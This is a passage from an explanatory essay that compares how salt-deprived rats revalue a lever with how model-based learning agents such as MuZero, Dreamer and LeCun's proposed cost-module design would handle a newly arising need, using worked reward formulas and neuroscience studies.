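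Murphy notes that a planner can reuse one model of the world for any reward function supplied later, which fits the rats well. The reward function still has to come from somewhere, and in the rats it was presumably inborn, since salt deficiency can kill. Dayan and Berridge wrote that nobody had yet proposed a complete algorithm for this kind of revaluation.

### What MuZero and Dreamer would do on the first trial

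In the experiment, the rats received the salt solution whether or not they approached the lever, so an agent that plans for reward would have had no reason to approach it. For the comparison, suppose instead that approaching the lever delivers the salt and staying away gives a reward of 0. The salt is worth −1 to an agent that has enough salt in its body and +1 to one that is short of it. The agent is trained only while it has enough salt.

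| System | Predicted reward for approaching, in balance | Predicted reward on the first trial when short of salt | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value, no model | −1 | −1 | Stays away |
| Reward predictor without the need as an input | −1 | −1 | Stays away |
| Reward predictor with the need as an input, always 0 in training | −1 | Undetermined | Depends on the initial weights |
| Same predictor, also trained on other salty foods in both states | −1 | About +1 | Approaches, if the policy allows it |
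| Predicted taste, scored by a built-in rule | −1 | +1 | Approaches |

The third row needs some explanation. Let the predictor be a simple formula in which salt and need are each 0 or 1:

r̂ = w₀ × salt + w₁ × salt × need

When the agent is in salt balance, need is 0, so the second term is always 0. Training sets w₀ to −1 but never changes w₁, the weight on the second term. If w₁ starts at 0, the prediction for a salt-deprived agent is −1, and if it starts at 0.5, the prediction is −0.5. The correct prediction requires w₁ = 2, but every value of w₁ fits the training data equally well.

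If the agent ate a few meals of another salty food while short of salt, the predictor would learn that salt is worth +1 in that state, which sets w₁ to 2. The lever's value would then change at once, even though the agent had never encountered the lever while short of salt. So a network can match the rats if it receives the need as an input, has learned what salt is worth under that need, and predicts saltiness in the same form whatever the cue. The rats had no such meals to learn from. The nearest equivalent for a network would be training across many simulated lives, some with a salt shortage, before the life in which it is tested.

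The third condition is harder for MuZero than for Dreamer. If a salty taste and a bitter one both gave −1 in training, MuZero could merge them in its latent state without penalty, and no later scoring could separate them. Dreamer reconstructs its observations, so if taste is one of them, training encourages its latent state to keep the two apart.

Even a corrected reward prediction might not change either agent's first move, because MuZero's policy prior and Dreamer's actor would still reflect training in normal sodium balance.

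An agent that stays away never tastes the salt, so its error persists, as it did with the underrated coin in the corridor. If the agent were forced to taste the salt, a step size of 0.5 would raise its prediction from −1 to 0 after one taste and to 0.5 after two. But the rats' first test gave no salt, so an agent that learned from it would have moved its prediction from −1 towards 0 and never above.

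### Explanations that need less planning

A rat might not have to look far ahead to do this. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates, in the 1980s, the idea that a cue's pull depends on the animal's present bodily state. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. It starts from the reward already learned for a cue and adjusts it by a number κ that stands for the state of the body and brain. Robinson and Berridge use a version that adds the logarithm of κ:

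adjusted value = r + log κ + γV(s′)

When κ is 1, the learned value does not change. If r = −1 and nothing follows, the value turns positive once κ exceeds about 2.7. In another version κ multiplies r, so any κ above 1 makes the value of a disgusting lever more negative.

Neither version explains where κ comes from. κ also has to apply to the salt lever but not the sugar lever, so the brain must know which taste each lever predicts, and a stored value doesn't record that. Dayan and Berridge (Berridge co-authored the formula) therefore treat it as a description of the change in value, not as a mechanism.

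According to Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, the cue comes to activate some of the brain's sensory regions for the taste, and so takes on some of the taste's appeal. This would explain why the rats nibbled a metal lever that had never been salty. The substitution is only partial. When a hungry rat has learned that another rat's arrival signals food, it greets and grooms the visitor and doesn't try to eat it.

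Dayan and Berridge count stimulus substitution as the simplest form of model-based prediction, because it still represents the outcome. They also cite a 1982 study in which rats without a neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with planning, could still revalue what they had learned when they became short of salt. This suggests that an inborn mechanism lower in the brain is enough for revaluation, at least for salt.

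Dopamine, a chemical messenger that many researchers link to learning from reward, may contribute to the lever's sudden appeal. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that a marker of nerve-cell activity rose most when the lever was combined with salt deficiency, including in the midbrain region where many dopamine cells lie. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in one of the main regions these cells supply left rats' appetite for salt unchanged. That experiment measured appetite for salt itself, not attraction to a cue, so it doesn't rule out a role for dopamine in the lever's appeal.

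### Rats that did have to learn

Rats don't always do this. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes compares the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes's essay replaces his *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which he now says contains many mistakes.

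The rats without that experience behaved as the table shows a network would with no data on the new need, so a learned reward predictor does resemble an animal in this case.

Byrnes explains both results with one model of the brain. A learning part makes a general prediction of how good things will be and many specific predictions, such as that salt is about to arrive. A hardwired part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, gives the specific predictions a positive or negative value according to the state of the body. The general prediction comes from past experience, so it can't reflect an unfamiliar need. The hardwired part can respond to a need the animal has never experienced, but only through the specific predictions that reach it.

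On this account, the important difference between the two experiments is timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the solution arrived as it withdrew. In the thirst experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before it could drink. Byrnes proposes that specific predictions fade within seconds or a few steps, while the general prediction lasts much longer.

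Byrnes's best evidence is a study in which Balleine trained rats while they were hungry and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever that gave access to food but seldom opened the flap to reach it. The flap may have smelled of food, which would make the flap a poor test of timing, but Byrnes reports that a 1995 follow-up also found that experience mattered more for distant consequences than for immediate ones.

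Dayan and Berridge discuss another explanation, by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. A rat in an unfamiliar state may correctly work out the new value of a drink but be unsure of it, and so follow an old habit until tasting the drink removes the doubt. Reactions to a cue may involve less doubt than chosen actions, because the rat doesn't also have to predict what its action will cause. Dayan and Berridge add that long training might make a prediction less specific, so that the rat expects something vaguely tasty rather than a particular food, and a change of need would affect that prediction less. MuZero's merging of salty and bitter would be an extreme case of this.

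Adding a gap of several seconds between the salt lever and the salt might distinguish Byrnes's account from Daw's. Byrnes's account predicts that the lever would lose much of its sudden appeal. If, as in Daw's account, doubt about an action's effects holds rats back, the gap should matter less, because the rat still has no action to evaluate.

### Agents with a built-in score

Most designers of learning agents write the reward function themselves. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing in nature sends an animal its reward, so the animal has to infer the value of what it senses. They draw on homeostatic reinforcement learning, which computes reward from the body's state. If θ* is the level that the body needs, θ the present level and θ′ the level after an action, then for a single need

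reward = |θ* − θ| − |θ* − θ′|

Suppose the body needs a sodium level of 10 and the solution adds 3. For an animal at 10, the solution raises the level to 13 and the reward is 0 − 3 = −3. For an animal at 5, it raises the level to 8 and the reward is 5 − 2 = +3. The sign changes without any new learning about reward. The agent must predict that the solution adds 3, but it can learn this while in balance. With several needs, the rule uses the combined distance from all the desired levels, so a very thirsty and slightly hungry agent gets more reward from water than from the same amount of food.

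Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, proposed a similar division for machines in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A world model predicts future states, a cost module scores them, and the agent looks for actions that lead to a low cost. The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix and training can't change. It measures the agent's discomfort, somewhat as pain and hunger do. TC is a trainable critic that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. If the intrinsic cost included a term for salt that depended on the body's need, such an agent could pass the first trial. It would still rely on the critic for anything beyond the steps it simulates, and the critic has learned only from a body that wasn't short of salt. Extra steps between the lever and the salt could therefore make the agent fail,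 much as Byrnes expects of rats.

V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that Meta released in 2025, uses part of this idea. It controls robot arms by searching for actions whose predicted latent state is closest to that of a picture of the goal. It needs no reward predictor, but a person supplies the goal, and nothing in the score corresponds to a need.

A fixed score doesn't correct errors in the predicted states, and such errors misled agents in Take Cover and Shooter even when their rewards were correct. So a built-in rule can cope with a new need, but unlike the learned predictor in Shooter, it can't adapt to a flawed model. It also has to identify salt in a latent state shaped by training, and Hibbard's utility functions have the same problem.

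Byrnes's model of the brain suggests a compromise. The agent learns to predict something that a sensor can check, such as salt on the tongue, and a fixed rule scores the prediction:

reward = predicted salt × (2 × need − 1)

With predicted salt at 1, this gives −1 when the agent's salt is in balance and +1 when it is short of salt. The salt prediction can still be wrong, and whether the agent discovers the error depends on its need for salt. Suppose the agent wrongly predicts 0.3 of salt for the lever that is followed by nothing. In balance, approaching that lever seems worth −0.3, so the agent stays away and does not correct the error. When it is short of salt, approaching seems worth +0.3, so the agent goes to the lever, tastes nothing and corrects the prediction.
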